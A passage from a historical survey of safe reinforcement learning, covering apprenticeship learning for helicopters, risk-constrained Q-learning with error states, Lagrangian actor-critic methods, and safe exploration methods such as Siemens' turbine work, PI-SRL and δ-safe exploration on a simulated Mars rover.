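and the algorithm stops after a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with $1/\alpha$, $1/\delta$ and the size of the problem. The necessary $N_T$ and $k_1$ are polynomial as well.

The proof relies on the model being accurate wherever the teacher often goes, so that it predicts the teacher's reward correctly. The agent could have chosen the teacher's policy, so whatever it chose must look at least as good in the model. If the chosen policy does clearly worse than the teacher's in reality, the model mispredicted its reward, which can happen only if the policy visits states and actions that the model describes badly. The failed trial therefore supplies data on those states and actions, and this can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate.

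Abbeel and Ng point out that the proof works even if the teacher's demonstrations are bad, as long as they pass through the good parts of the state space.

A polynomial bound can still be too large to be practical. For the finite case, the number of demonstrations they prove sufficient includes the factor $4096\,|S|^3|A|H^5R_{\max}^3/\alpha^3$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With ten states, two actions, ten steps, rewards up to 1, $\alpha = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the full formula gives about 17 trillion demonstrations. Bounds of this kind are usually very loose, and the theorem is more useful for explaining why the procedure works than for estimating how much data it needs.

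The theorem also doesn't limit the harm done during learning. It counts a crash as a trial with a low total reward, and the proof relies on failed trials to correct the model. It also assumes that the agent can always begin another trial, which a crash prevents. The case for safety rests on the informal claim that policies designed to do the task well "tend to be more benign" than policies designed to explore. Abbeel and Ng had some evidence for this, since they had flown many dozens of the first kind and none had jerked the helicopter back and forth as the pilot did.

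That claim is plausible for hovering, where flying well mostly means flying gently. It is less plausible for the turbine, because a model fitted to records of cautious operation might well predict that fuel 0.8 is harmless and earns more reward. The agent's best attempt would then damage the turbine in its first trial.

A blog post about the paper, *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, called the general idea very compelling but raised the concern that errors can compound when an approximate policy is built on an approximate model. García and Fernández objected that the quality of the demonstrations heavily limits what the learner can achieve, and that a learner exploring beyond them must again work out what to do in states no teacher has visited. In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (2011), Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison restored some exploration,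 because an agent that relies on demonstrations doesn't necessarily explore its environment.

### The helicopter competitions

The Stanford work also gave other groups a test problem. The reinforcement learning competitions of 2008 and 2009 included a simulated helicopter that had to hover as close as possible to a fixed point, with a very large negative reward for crashing. The competition software included a baseline controller that could keep the helicopter in the air but did not hover very precisely.

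Koppejan and Whiteson's *Neuroevolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Generalized Helicopter Control* (2009) describes the entry that won in 2008, when the wind varied from run to run. They used neuroevolution, a form of policy search that keeps a population of neural networks, scores each one by running it, and breeds the next generation from the best with random changes. They started from a network whose weights reproduced the baseline controller, because random networks would mostly crash. Their longer 2011 article extended the work to harder versions of the task.

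José Antonio Martín H. and Javier de Lope won in 2009, also with evolved networks. They put several crash-free controllers into the first generation, including the one from the competition software. García and Fernández, in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012), explain that Martín H. and de Lope then limited mutation and crossover, the mixing of two parents' weights, to tiny changes in these controllers. This is a sensible precaution because two networks can both fly well with quite different weights, and an even mixture of them may not fly at all. However, it also keeps the search close to what the initial controllers already do.

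The rules gave entrants little reason to care about crashes during training. They could practise on a few example helicopters beforehand, and only the later test runs counted. An entrant who evolved 50 networks for 100 generations and crashed one in ten of them would have lost 500 helicopters without penalty, using up only computing time. Crashes in the test runs did count, and the agent still had to adapt during those runs because the conditions were new, so entrants had some reason to avoid reckless learning then.

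Starting from a working controller was thus mainly a way to find a good policy quickly. García and Fernández acknowledge that fewer crashes during learning were an indirect benefit, and that not all such methods were designed for risky tasks. They also call Koppejan and Whiteson's algorithm "somewhat ad-hoc". Their survey nevertheless lists both competition entries under safe reinforcement learning, which makes the field look more active in 2009 than it would have seemed to the entrants.

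The competitions provided a common test problem, which earlier work on risk had lacked, but the score measured how well a helicopter hovered and did not count how many crashed during learning. García and Fernández later used the 2009 task to study crashes during learning. Risk also became an explicit topic within policy search around that time. Examples include Kuindersma's 2012 thesis, *Variable Risk Policy Search for Dynamic Robot Control*, which Barto co-supervised, and a policy-gradient method by Castro and colleagues that limits the variance of the return.

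## Danger separated from reward: error states and constraints, 1998 to 2012

The helicopter competitions treated a crash as a very large negative reward, which put crashing and imprecise hovering on the same scale. A few researchers used a separate signal for danger, so the agent could learn both how much reward a policy collected and how likely it was to fail. The user could then set a limit on the probability of failure. Most later work on constraints builds on this separation.

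### Ranking two objectives

*Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, 1998) studied agents that receive several rewards at once and never add them up. Its example is an ass standing halfway between two plates of food. If the ass walks to one plate, somebody may steal the other, so it stays put and starves. A sensible compromise is to lose as few plates as possible while eating enough to stay alive.

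Gabor and colleagues rank the two objectives. The agent first compares policies by how much food they provide, but food beyond what is needed for survival doesn't count. Many policies therefore tie, and the agent picks the one among them that loses the fewest plates. The researchers remark that Asimov's laws of robotics are ranked in the same way.

Q-learning needs a rule that works one step at a time, but cutting off the surplus at every step can give a different result from cutting it off once at the end. Suppose the ass needs 10 units of food, and a path leads with equal probability to 20 units or to none. The average is 10, which is enough. But a step-by-step rule caps the 20 at 10 before averaging it with 0, so it values the path at only 5 and rejects it. Any policy that the rule accepts does meet the requirement, but the rule can reject good ones. A 2004 revision of the paper thanks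 Peter Geibel for finding a flaw in how the original converted the constrained problem into an unconstrained one.

Gabor and colleagues tested ranked objectives on noughts and crosses, where the agent's first objective was not to lose and its second was to finish quickly. Against a partly random opponent, the agent with both objectives avoided defeat in 96% of the possible endings, compared with 74% for an agent with only the first. They attributed the difference to exploration, because the second objective made untried moves look attractive. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn ranked objectives, but it has little to do with danger.

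### Risk as a second value function

Geibel applied the idea to safety in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (2001), where some states are fatal and a policy's risk is the probability that it ends up in one of them. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) gives the full account and renames them error states. An error state, such as an explosion in a chemical plant, ends the run and counts as a failure whatever the reward.

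With $\Phi$ for the set of error states, the risk of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is

$$\rho^\pi(s) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi\left(s_t \in \Phi \text{ for some } t \mid s_0 = s\right)$$

Geibel and Wysotzki's main observation is that an agent can learn this probability in the same way as it learns a value. They add a second signal $c_t$, which is 1 when a run ends in an error state and 0 at every other step. Over a whole run, the signal adds up to 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is just the probability that it is 1, so

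$$\rho^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} c_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

This risk has the same form as an expected return without discounting, so the agent can keep a second table $\bar Q(s,a)$ for risk alongside the usual $Q(s,a)$ and update both after every step. This works only if the run ends at the first failure. If the agent carried on afterwards, the sum would be the expected number of failures, which can exceed 1 and so is not a probability.

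The problem is then to maximise the expected return while keeping the risk at or below a threshold $\omega$ that the user chooses:

$$\max_\pi V^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho^\pi(s) \le \omega \;\text{ for every starting state } s \text{ of interest}$$

Geibel and Wysotzki's problem is a constrained Markov decision process. Operations researchers had long solved such problems by linear programming, but here the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that Fulkerson, Littman and Keim had sketched a similar approach in 1998 for planning with a known model.

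### Raising the weight until the risk is too high

Geibel and Wysotzki turn the two tables into one objective with a weight $\xi$ on value:

$$Q_\xi(s,a) = \xi\, Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,a)$$

The algorithm searches for the largest acceptable weight:

1. Set $\xi = 0$, so that only risk matters, and learn the policy with the lowest risk. If even this policy exceeds $\omega$, the problem has no solution.
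2. Raise $\xi$ slightly and continue learning from the existing estimates until the policy settles.
3. Repeat until the risk in some state of interest rises above $\omega$, and keep the best policy that stayed within the limit.

For the turbine, suppose each day is a separate run, a wreck is an error state, and a day with a wreck earns nothing. The cautious policy earns 100 with no risk. The ambitious policy earns 112 on 99% of days, for an average of 110.88, with a risk of 1%. If the risk limit $\omega$ is 0.5%, the agent starts with the cautious policy. Once the weight $\xi$ passes about 0.00092, the ambitious policy scores higher, but its risk is over the limit, so the algorithm stops and returns the cautious one. If the ambitious policy causes a wreck only once in 1,000 days, it scores higher at a much smaller $\xi$, and its 0.1% risk is within the limit, so the agent keeps it.

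Geibel and Wysotzki point out that when value and risk use the same discount factor, maximising the weighted objective for any fixed weight $\xi$ is equivalent to maximising reward with a penalty of $1/\xi$ for entering an error state. In the turbine example, the two switching points correspond to penalties of 1,088 and 11,888, the break-even penalties for these two wreck rates. Their method is still an improvement, because the user states a tolerable probability of failure and the algorithm works out the penalty.

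They also had a moral reason for separating the two signals. The return in a chemical plant measures its yield, and they thought it inappropriate to include the cost of an explosion in the return, for example "when human lives are affected". This argument is weaker than the practical one. A plant manager who accepts a 1% risk to raise the yield has implicitly weighed explosions against yield, and the final value of $\xi$ roughly indicates the weight. But the manager can at least see the probability and defend it, while a single score hides it. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) still argue in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* that any single number masks the trade-off between safety and performance.

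The algorithm searches only deterministic policies, which Geibel and Wysotzki preferred partly because they make the agent's behaviour more predictable. This restriction can reduce the reward considerably. In the earlier example with actions A and B, the algorithm could earn at most 4 instead of 5.8.

If the agent discounts rewards but not risk, there may be no single deterministic policy that is best from every state, and learning can oscillate. Discounting the risk as well prevents the oscillation but understates the probability of failure. Sixteen years later, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) took up nearly the same problem in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and wrote that existing solutions still didn't fully address it.

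### A grid with two dangerous edges

The first test was a six-by-six grid whose left column and bottom row were error states. One goal was in the far corner, and the other was next to both dangerous edges. Each move went in the wrong direction with probability 0.21. Reaching a goal earned a reward of 1, all other rewards were 0, and a discount factor of 0.9 made reaching a goal sooner more valuable. Geibel and Wysotzki set $\omega$, the maximum allowed risk, at 0.13.

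Under the policy with the lowest risk, the agent often walks to the distant goal even when the other goal is closer. This policy has a value of 0.442, averaged over the starting squares. Under the policy with the highest value, 0.46, the agent goes to the nearer goal more often, and the risk exceeds 13% when it starts from either of two squares. The algorithm stopped at $\xi = 0.64$ with a policy between these two, which Geibel and Wysotzki report as safe when the agent starts from any of the 25 squares that aren't error states.

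That last result seems slightly too good. If the three wrong directions are equally likely, each step beside an edge carries a 7% chance of slipping over it. Under the published policy, two squares are two steps along an edge from the nearer goal, and a direct calculation puts their risk at about 14.5%. The agent's learned estimates were probably a little low. The excess is small, but it shows that the algorithm enforces the limit on the estimated risk, which may differ from the true risk.

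### The feed tank

The second test came from chemical engineering. A tank collects liquid from other parts of a plant and feeds a distillation column, which works best at a steady flow of 0.8. The inflow is random and varies widely over the 16 time steps. At each step the controller picks an outflow between 0.55 and 1.05, and the penalty is the squared difference between that outflow and 0.8. The tank starts at a level of 0.4, and a level below 0.25 or above 0.75 is an error state.

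In 2002, Li and three colleagues published an analytical solution that relied on linear dynamics and Gaussian inflows. Their controller fixes all 16 outflows in advance. Geibel and Wysotzki trained one agent that also fixes its outflows in advance and another that observes the tank level at every step. The table gives the total squared deviation from the ideal flow, so lower is better. The agents' figures are averages over ten learning runs.

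| Controller | Allowed risk 20% | Allowed risk 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, outflows fixed in advance | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, outflows fixed in advance | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, observes the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The agent that observes the level did best by a wide margin, but it had information that the analytical controller lacked. In the fairer comparison, between the two controllers that fix their outflows in advance, the learned one did better at a risk of 20% and worse at 10%. The main advantage of learning is that it needs fewer assumptions. In a harder version, the controller also had to keep the concentrations of two substances within limits, the dynamics were nonlinear, and the inflow concentrations had a two-peaked distribution. The agent still learned a range of policies, but the lowest risk it reached was 6.2%, so none would have met a limit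 of 5%.

The tank also provided Geibel and Wysotzki's best argument against the older measures of risk. A controller that always chooses an outflow of 0.8 gets a penalty of zero every time. Its return has no variance and its worst return is the best possible, so it is optimal under both the variance and worst-case criteria. But with average inflows, the level rises to 0.74 after four steps, just under the limit of 0.75. Because the inflows vary, the tank has about a 30% chance of being over the limit at that step alone.

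Geibel and Wysotzki ran Neuneier and Mihatsch's algorithm on the tank and found that it learned this constant policy almost regardless of its risk parameter. The reward left out the overflow. A penalty for overflow would have restored the variance, but the designer would again have to choose that penalty. In the grid world, where the agent does lose its reward when it fails, the worst-case criterion did not help either, because every policy can slip into an error state, as on Gaskett's cliff.

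### Learning the risk by failing

García and Fernández object that the agent has to visit error states repeatedly to learn the risk, citing helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies as examples. To estimate a risk of 1% with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, an agent needs about 2,500 runs of the same policy, and about 25 of them will end in failure. Starting the search from the least risky policy and approaching the risk limit from below gives some protection, but the algorithm doesn't know at first which policy is least risky and can only learn this by entering error states.

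This was not a problem for the tank, which was only simulated, but the method could not be used on a real plant unless someone supplied the risk estimates beforehand. Later researchers tried to remove this limitation. For example, in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) aimed to bound the number of violations at any point during training.

Geibel and Wysotzki's agent stores value and risk in separate tables and combines them only to choose an action, so both estimates remain available. Law's objection to distorted estimates, which García and Fernández also raise against this approach, therefore seems mistaken here.

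### A price that can fall as well as rise

Geibel and Wysotzki's weight only goes up, and then the search ends. Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, came to constrained learning from control theory. In an actor-critic algorithm, one component (the actor) adjusts the policy while another (the critic) estimates how good the current policy is. For a constrained problem, the algorithm also has to learn the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the price on each unit of cost. A typical update is

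$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left\{0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(\text{estimated cost} - d)\right\}$$

where $d$ is the limit and $\beta$ is a small step size.

Changing $\lambda$ also changes the best policy, but Borkar's analysis uses the envelope theorem from economics, which says that this indirect effect on the maximum of the Lagrangian can be ignored for a small change. With actions A and B and a limit of 0.3, when $\lambda$ is 5, the agent always plays A and exceeds the limit by 0.7. Raising $\lambda$ to 5.1 lowers the maximum of the Lagrangian from 6.5 to 6.43, a drop of 0.07, which is 0.7 times the change in $\lambda$. The algorithm therefore only needs to measure how far the cost is from its limit to find the right direction for $\lambda$. It also needs to change $\lambda$ much more slowly than the policy, and the policy more slowly than the critic's estimates, so that the faster components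 have roughly adjusted before the slower ones change much.

*An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation* (Bhatnagar, 2010) extended this kind of algorithm to problems that have several constraints and are too large for a table of values. Deep learning methods of the following decade often used the same adjustable multiplier.

### Limits on averages and limits on probabilities

In *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* (2006), Geibel distinguished a limit on the average cost over many runs from a limit on the probability that a single run's cost exceeds a set amount. The two coincide for a single error signal that is 0 or 1, but they can be very different for other costs. Suppose a robot's battery holds 100 units. A policy that needs 50 units on half of its runs and 150 on the other half satisfies a limit of 100 on average use, but leaves the robot stranded half the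 time.

A limit on the average can enforce a limit on the probability, but only crudely. By Markov's inequality, the chance of needing 100 units or more is at most the average use divided by 100. To guarantee a chance of at most 5% with this bound, the robot would have to average no more than 5 units, so it would probably hardly move.

Geibel compared four methods on 20 small, artificial problems, randomly generated with up to 50 states. Linear programming, which needs a known model, did best. The weighted method from 2005 came close, which surprised him because linear programming can also find randomised policies, but the best policies rarely needed randomisation. A version of Gabor and colleagues' step-by-step rule gave acceptable but less stable results. Adding the cost so far to the state, which many practitioners would try first, did worst because it made the problem much larger. Geibel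 notes that one can construct cases where the weighted method does much worse than it did here.

He also wrote that problems with several competing objectives "have hardly been considered in RL", five years after his first paper on one. Basic questions about how hard such problems are to solve stayed open for much longer. McMahan's *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gave a fast approximation method that covers both kinds of limit, but its solutions can exceed those limits by a small amount.

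### Constraints for other purposes

Several researchers used constraints for reasons that had little to do with accidents. Uchibe and Doya, who were interested in how robots develop skills, published a paper in 2007 and a book chapter in 2009, both titled *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards*. Their agent maximises an intrinsic reward, which it computes from its own sensors, while keeping the average of each extrinsic reward above a threshold. The designer provides the extrinsic rewards to mark important events.

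They used policy search. The agent estimates how a small change in its policy parameters would affect each average reward. If no constraint is at its limit, it changes the parameters in the direction that increases the intrinsic reward fastest. If a constraint is at its limit, the agent removes the part of that change that would affect the constraint. If it has already broken the constraint, it also adds a change back toward satisfying it.

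In a test with three states, one action gave a reward of 2 on the main objective and 1, −1 and 0 on three constrained rewards, each of which had to average at least 0. An agent that added up all four rewards learned to take this action because they totaled 2, and so broke one of the constraints. Uchibe and Doya's method satisfied all three early in training and found the best policy. However, when controlling a simulated robot arm, the agent kept touching a forbidden object for about the first 1,000 episodes. As with Geibel and Wysotzki's method, the constraint applied to the finished policy, and the agent learned to satisfy it by violating it during training.

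The most practical application was tax collection. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) describes a system built for New York State's tax department that recommends which action to take on each overdue taxpayer. The law requires a warrant before the state can seize property, and the department has limited staff, so the value of issuing a warrant today depends on whether anyone will be free to act on it later.

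Abe and colleagues applied their constraints at every step, whereas the standard constrained problem only limits the total over time. They did this because a tax office can't use twice its staff today and make up for it next month. Their algorithm picks the best allocation of actions across the whole population of taxpayers within the available resources, while ordinary Q-learning picks the best action for each taxpayer separately. In the linear version, the algorithm finds this allocation by solving a small linear program at each round of learning.

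The system learned from historical records, so it didn't have to experiment on taxpayers. It began operating in December 2009, and the state's collections from overdue accounts rose by $83 million, or 8%, from 2009 to 2010 with the same resources, though a comparison of two years can't show how much of that increase came from the system. Most work on constrained learning at the time used toy problems rather than real deployments like this one.

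Dotan Di Castro, Aviv Tamar and Shie Mannor brought the constrained form back to finance in 2012. According to García and Fernández, the three maximised the expected return while keeping its variance below a threshold, and made the problem unconstrained by penalising violations. They tested the method on a portfolio with one asset that is easy to sell and another that is hard to sell and may default. The risk-neutral policy earned more but was riskier. A policy trained to maximise the Sharpe ratio (the mean return divided by its standard deviation) almost never bought the asset that might default.

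A variance limit suits an investor, who can lose only money. It would not have protected the feed tank, because the controller that always chooses 0.8 has zero variance and so satisfies any such limit.

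## Safe exploration becomes a problem in its own right, 2007 to 2012

Geibel and Wysotzki's feed tank and Uchibe and Doya's robot arm existed only in simulation, so their agents could learn limits by violating them. Engineers at Siemens in Munich, where Neuneier and Mihatsch had worked on risk ten years earlier, wanted to use reinforcement learning on real gas turbines. In simulation, their algorithms could already optimise a turbine from a feasible amount of data. But the data had to cover a wide range of operating states, and a turbine's existing controller keeps it within a narrow range. To collect the data, the engineers had to run a working turbine outside that range without damaging it.

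Alexander Hans, Daniel Schneegaß, Anton Schäfer and Steffen Udluft took up the problem of safe exploration. The first German patent application was filed on 31 October 2007, and the international one followed in September 2008. The application later appeared in English as *Method for the Computer-Assisted Exploration of States of a Technical System* (Hans, Schneegass and colleagues, 2010). The four also presented the work at a German workshop in December 2007. In their paper for its *Proceedings 17. Workshop Computational Intelligence* (Mikut and Reischl, 2007), they criticized earlier research on risk for changing only the objective and ignoring the need to avoid unsafe states during exploration.

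Hans and colleagues added in their 2008 English paper that the earlier methods turn into ordinary reinforcement learning when nothing in the system is random, as in their simulated turbine. This is true of Heger's worst-case rule and Neuneier and Mihatsch's weighting of surprises. It seems wrong for Geibel's method, which limits the probability of failure and so still rules out a policy that is certain to fail.

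### States that look fine and are already lost

On this turbine, a high reward can come just before unavoidable damage. With the fuel at 0.9 and the humming at 5, the reward is about 2.3. Even if the controller then cuts the fuel at every step, the reward two steps later is −4.7, below the damage limit of −1.

Hans and colleagues therefore classified states by what can happen next:

- A transition is fatal if its reward is below the limit.
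- A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow.
- A state is critical if it is not supercritical but at least one action there could cause a fatal transition or lead to a supercritical state.
- All other states are safe.

Suppose an agent starts the turbine from zero and raises the fuel at every step. The reward goes up each time. At fuel 0.85 the humming is only 0.98, but the state is critical. If the agent now cuts the fuel at every step, the reward never falls below about −0.23. If it raises the fuel once more, it earns 3.14, its best reward so far, but damage becomes unavoidable. One step later, at fuel 0.95, the humming is 3.35. Even if the agent starts cutting the fuel immediately, the humming climbs to 59 and the reward falls to −138.

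### A safety function and a backup policy

The agent needs a way to tell when another step would be unsafe. Hans and colleagues gave it a backup policy, a controller that brings the turbine back to familiar, safe states. They also gave it a safety function, $R_{\min}(s,a)$, which estimates the lowest reward the agent would receive if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then followed the backup policy.

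For example, suppose the backup policy is the turbine's existing controller, which has a fuel threshold of 0.4. At fuel 0.7 and humming 1, the agent can raise the fuel and hand over to this controller, and the lowest reward on the way back is about 0.39. If the humming is 2, raising the fuel earns 1.9 at first, but the reward drops to −1.02 five steps into the return. Raising the fuel is therefore acceptable only when the humming is 1, although it looks harmless in both cases when the agent does it.

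The agent isn't given the turbine's equations, so it has to learn $R_{\min}$ from experience. Each time it tries a new action, it then follows the backup policy back to safety and records the lowest reward along the way. To predict $R_{\min}$ for an untried action, it fits a quadratic surface to about ten of the nearest recorded cases. If the prediction is below −1, it classifies the action as unsafe and avoids it.

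Where no safe controller exists, the agent can learn a backup policy from a teacher's records. A policy that maximises the return won't do, since it may accept a fatal step for the sake of later rewards. The agent instead maximises the lowest single reward to come:

$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'}\,\min\left\{ r(s,a,s'),\; \max_{a'} Q_{\min}(s',a') \right\}$$

This resembles Heger's worst-case criterion, but Heger's applies to the total. Here a thousand good steps cannot make up for one bad one.

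The agent also explores gradually outward from the states it meets while following the backup policy at the start, which have level 0. A new state reached by an exploratory action has a level one higher than the state before it, and a new state met on the way back keeps the level of the state before it. The agent tries every action it considers safe at one level before moving to the next, so it rarely has to predict far beyond its data.

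Hans and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first run used the existing controller as the backup policy and took about 52,000 steps. The second used a backup policy learned from only 324 recorded transitions and took about 98,000 steps. Neither run included a fatal transition. The learned backup policy reduced humming more slowly, so the safety function rejected more actions and the agent explored a smaller area.

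They then computed policies from the collected data. With simple dynamic programming, the policies averaged a reward of 1.164 for the first run and 1.132 for the second. With neural fitted Q-iteration, which estimates action values with a neural network, both averaged 1.166, equal to the optimum. All of these policies outperformed the existing controller, which averages about 0.73.

The test was easy, though, because the simulated turbine has only two variables and no randomness, and there is no proof that the safety function's errors will stay small elsewhere. Hans and colleagues listed random systems, systems with many variables and the safety function's error as open questions. Their definitions also become very strict when there is noise. If every action has some tiny chance of eventually causing damage, every state is supercritical and no safe policy exists.

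Industrial interest in safe exploration continued. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* again concerns measurements on gas turbines and combustion engines, and trains a classifier to tell safe regions from unsafe ones. Udluft is also an inventor on a later Siemens patent, *Method for the computerized control and/or regulation of a technical system* (Brummel, Dull and colleagues, 2018), which adds an exploration rule and a simulation model to an existing controller.

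### A teacher for unfamiliar states

Javier García and Fernando Fernández, at the Universidad Carlos III in Madrid, also relied on an existing controller, but they wanted a method for continuous problems with many variables. They published a first version in 2011 and the full account in December 2012. Their algorithm, PI-SRL (policy improvement through safe reinforcement learning), starts from a teacher that is safe but mediocre.

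In the first stage, the agent copies the teacher. It stores cases, each with a state and the action to take there. When it meets a state, it looks up the nearest stored one. If the distance is at most a threshold $\theta$, the state counts as known and the agent repeats the stored action. Otherwise the teacher acts and the agent stores the state and the teacher's action as a new case.

García and Fernández first tried recording everything the teacher did and imitating the record. On the simulated helicopter this failed even with 600,000 stored cases, because small copying errors added up until the helicopter reached a state the teacher had never visited, and it crashed. Asking the teacher what to do in unfamiliar states supplied the missing cases, and with this method fewer than 50,000 cases were enough.

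In the second stage, the agent tries to improve:

1. In a known state, it takes the stored action plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, which García and Fernández call the risk parameter.
2. In an unknown state, the teacher takes over until the agent is back among known states.
3. If the trial's total reward is within 5% of the best so far, the agent updates its memory. It adds the new cases, and replaces a stored action if the noisy one turned out better than predicted.

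PI-SRL treats a state as risky when it is unfamiliar, regardless of the variance of the return, and the agent never has to learn the probability of an error state. This measure is weak because an unfamiliar state may be harmless or already beyond recovery. For example, a teacher that takes over the turbine at fuel 0.9 and humming 5 can't save it. The safety function of Hans and colleagues is at least meant to predict whether the agent can get back to safety, whereas PI-SRL relies on small noise to keep the agent from moving too far from familiar states before the teacher steps in.

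### Cars, poles, helicopters and companies

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on four simulated tasks. In the first, a car had to drive around an obstacle into a garage. The teacher took the longer route and scored 4.75 per trial. With $\sigma = 0.0009$, the agent had no collisions in 500 trials but scored barely higher than the teacher. With $\sigma = 0.09$, it found a shorter route on the other side of the obstacle and averaged about 6.1, but had about 79 collisions.

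In the second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the failure rate fell as the agent learned. In the high-noise runs there were 126 failures in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the next 8,000. The reward was highest with the pole upright and the cart in the middle of the track, so each improvement took the agent further from failure, whereas in the parking task a better route meant driving closer to the obstacle.

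The helicopter results are probably the best evidence for the method. García and Fernández used the hovering task from the 2009 competition, with these average rewards per episode over 5,000 episodes (the teacher's figure comes from a separate evaluation):

| Controller | Average reward per episode | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −78,000 | none |
| PI-SRL, medium noise | −36,000 | none |
| PI-SRL, high noise | −15,100 | a few |
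| Winner of the 2009 competition | −14,300 | significantly more |

With medium noise, the learner incurred less than half the teacher's penalty and never crashed. García and Fernández describe this result as weak, but avoiding crashes while improving that much would matter to the owner of a real helicopter.

In the fourth task, the agent ran a company in a business simulator and set ten quantities, such as prices and advertising budgets, in each of 52 rounds. Low and medium noise caused no bankruptcies. A higher level produced the highest earnings but also a few bankruptcies. García and Fernández also ran Geibel and Wysotzki's method for comparison. It went bankrupt too rarely to learn the risk function it needed to act cautiously.

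The right amount of noise is hard to know beforehand. The best setting was 0.00009 for the pole and 90 for the company, partly because the actions have different scales. García and Fernández suggest starting with very little noise and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too high. On a real machine, tuning the noise this way would cause accidents.

The teacher's safety also depends on conditions staying the same. When García and Fernández tripled the random disturbance in the car's steering after the copying stage, the car kept hitting the wall even with $\sigma = 0$. The teacher doesn't have to be perfect, though. An agent that started from a helicopter policy that crashed occasionally still learned a near-optimal one, with more crashes on the way. When the initial policy crashed in nearly every episode, the agent improved somewhat and then stopped improving.

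### Always being able to go home

Neither of these methods comes with a guarantee. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel (2012) wanted a guarantee and looked for a way to explore deliberately while staying safe. Abbeel had earlier proposed learning from a pilot's demonstrations to avoid deliberate exploration.

Moldovan and Abbeel started from an assumption that most exploration algorithms make, called ergodicity, which says that the agent can get from any state to any other. If that is true, every mistake is reversible and the agent can try everything. The assumption fails where safety matters, because a crashed helicopter can't fly back. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore turned it into a requirement that an agent may follow an exploration policy only if it would probably be able to return.

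The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities $P$, but has a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over what they might be. It leaves its home state $s_0$ under an exploration policy $\pi_o$. At a random time $T$ somebody recalls it, and it switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is δ-safe if

$$\exists\,\pi_r:\quad \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\;\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\left[\,\Pr\nolimits^{P}_{\pi_r}\left(\text{reach } s_0 \mid S_T\right)\right] \ge \delta$$

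where $S_T$ is the state at the moment of recall. With δ = 0.98, the agent must have at least a 98% chance of getting home, averaged over everything it doesn't know.

Moldovan and Abbeel explain why simpler definitions of safety fail. One definition lists the safe states and actions and forbids the rest. Such a list is not enough because safety depends on the whole policy. If a bridge gives way on 1% of crossings, a policy that crosses it twice succeeds 98% of the time, but a policy that crosses it a hundred times succeeds 37% of the time. Another definition requires that a way back exist in each possible world. This fails if the way back is on the left in one world and on the right in another, and the agent can't tell which world it is in.

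The third is to plan with the average of all possible worlds. Suppose a gate either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the average world it opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps trying is sure to get through eventually, but the real chance is 50%, however often it tries. For this reason Moldovan and Abbeel criticised Hans and colleagues, who judged safety by a best estimate and ignored how uncertain it was.

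### A hard problem and a cautious substitute

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. The proof uses 3SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether all the clauses in a logical formula can be true at once, when each clause offers three alternatives. Moldovan and Abbeel turn the formula into a map in which each clause is a stage with three possible passages, and a passage is open only if its part of the formula is true. The agent must pass through every stage to get home, so it has some chance of returning only if the formula has a solution. A fast general test for whether a δ-safe policy exists would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

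They got around this by enforcing a stricter condition that is easy to compute. It does use the average world, but adds a penalty for uncertainty to every action:

$$\sigma_\beta(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\left[\min\left(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - \mathbb{E}_\beta[P(s' \mid s,a)]\right)\right]$$

If a move certainly works or certainly fails, the penalty is zero. If the agent doesn't know whether the move works and gives it probability $p$ of working, the penalty is $-2p(1-p)$, which is largest at −0.5 for an even chance. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that with this correction the chance of getting home in the average world is never higher than the true chance. It can be lower, and in one of their examples the estimated chance of getting stuck was twice the true one.

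The calculation has two steps:

1. Find the best return policy in the corrected average world. This gives each state a number $v(s)$, a lower bound on the chance of getting home from there.
2. Find the policy that explores most, subject to an average of $v$ along the way, less the penalties, that is at least δ.

The second step is a constrained Markov decision process, which Moldovan and Abbeel solved by linear programming. The resulting policy usually chooses at random between several actions in some states. This sometimes made the agent wander aimlessly, so they had it take the safest of those actions instead.

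### A rover on Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel's main experiment used height data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily drive into a crater and never get out. It measured nearby terrain precisely and distant terrain less well, and it replanned after every step for 15,000 steps. Its score was how much uncertainty it removed from the map.

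| Required chance of return | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

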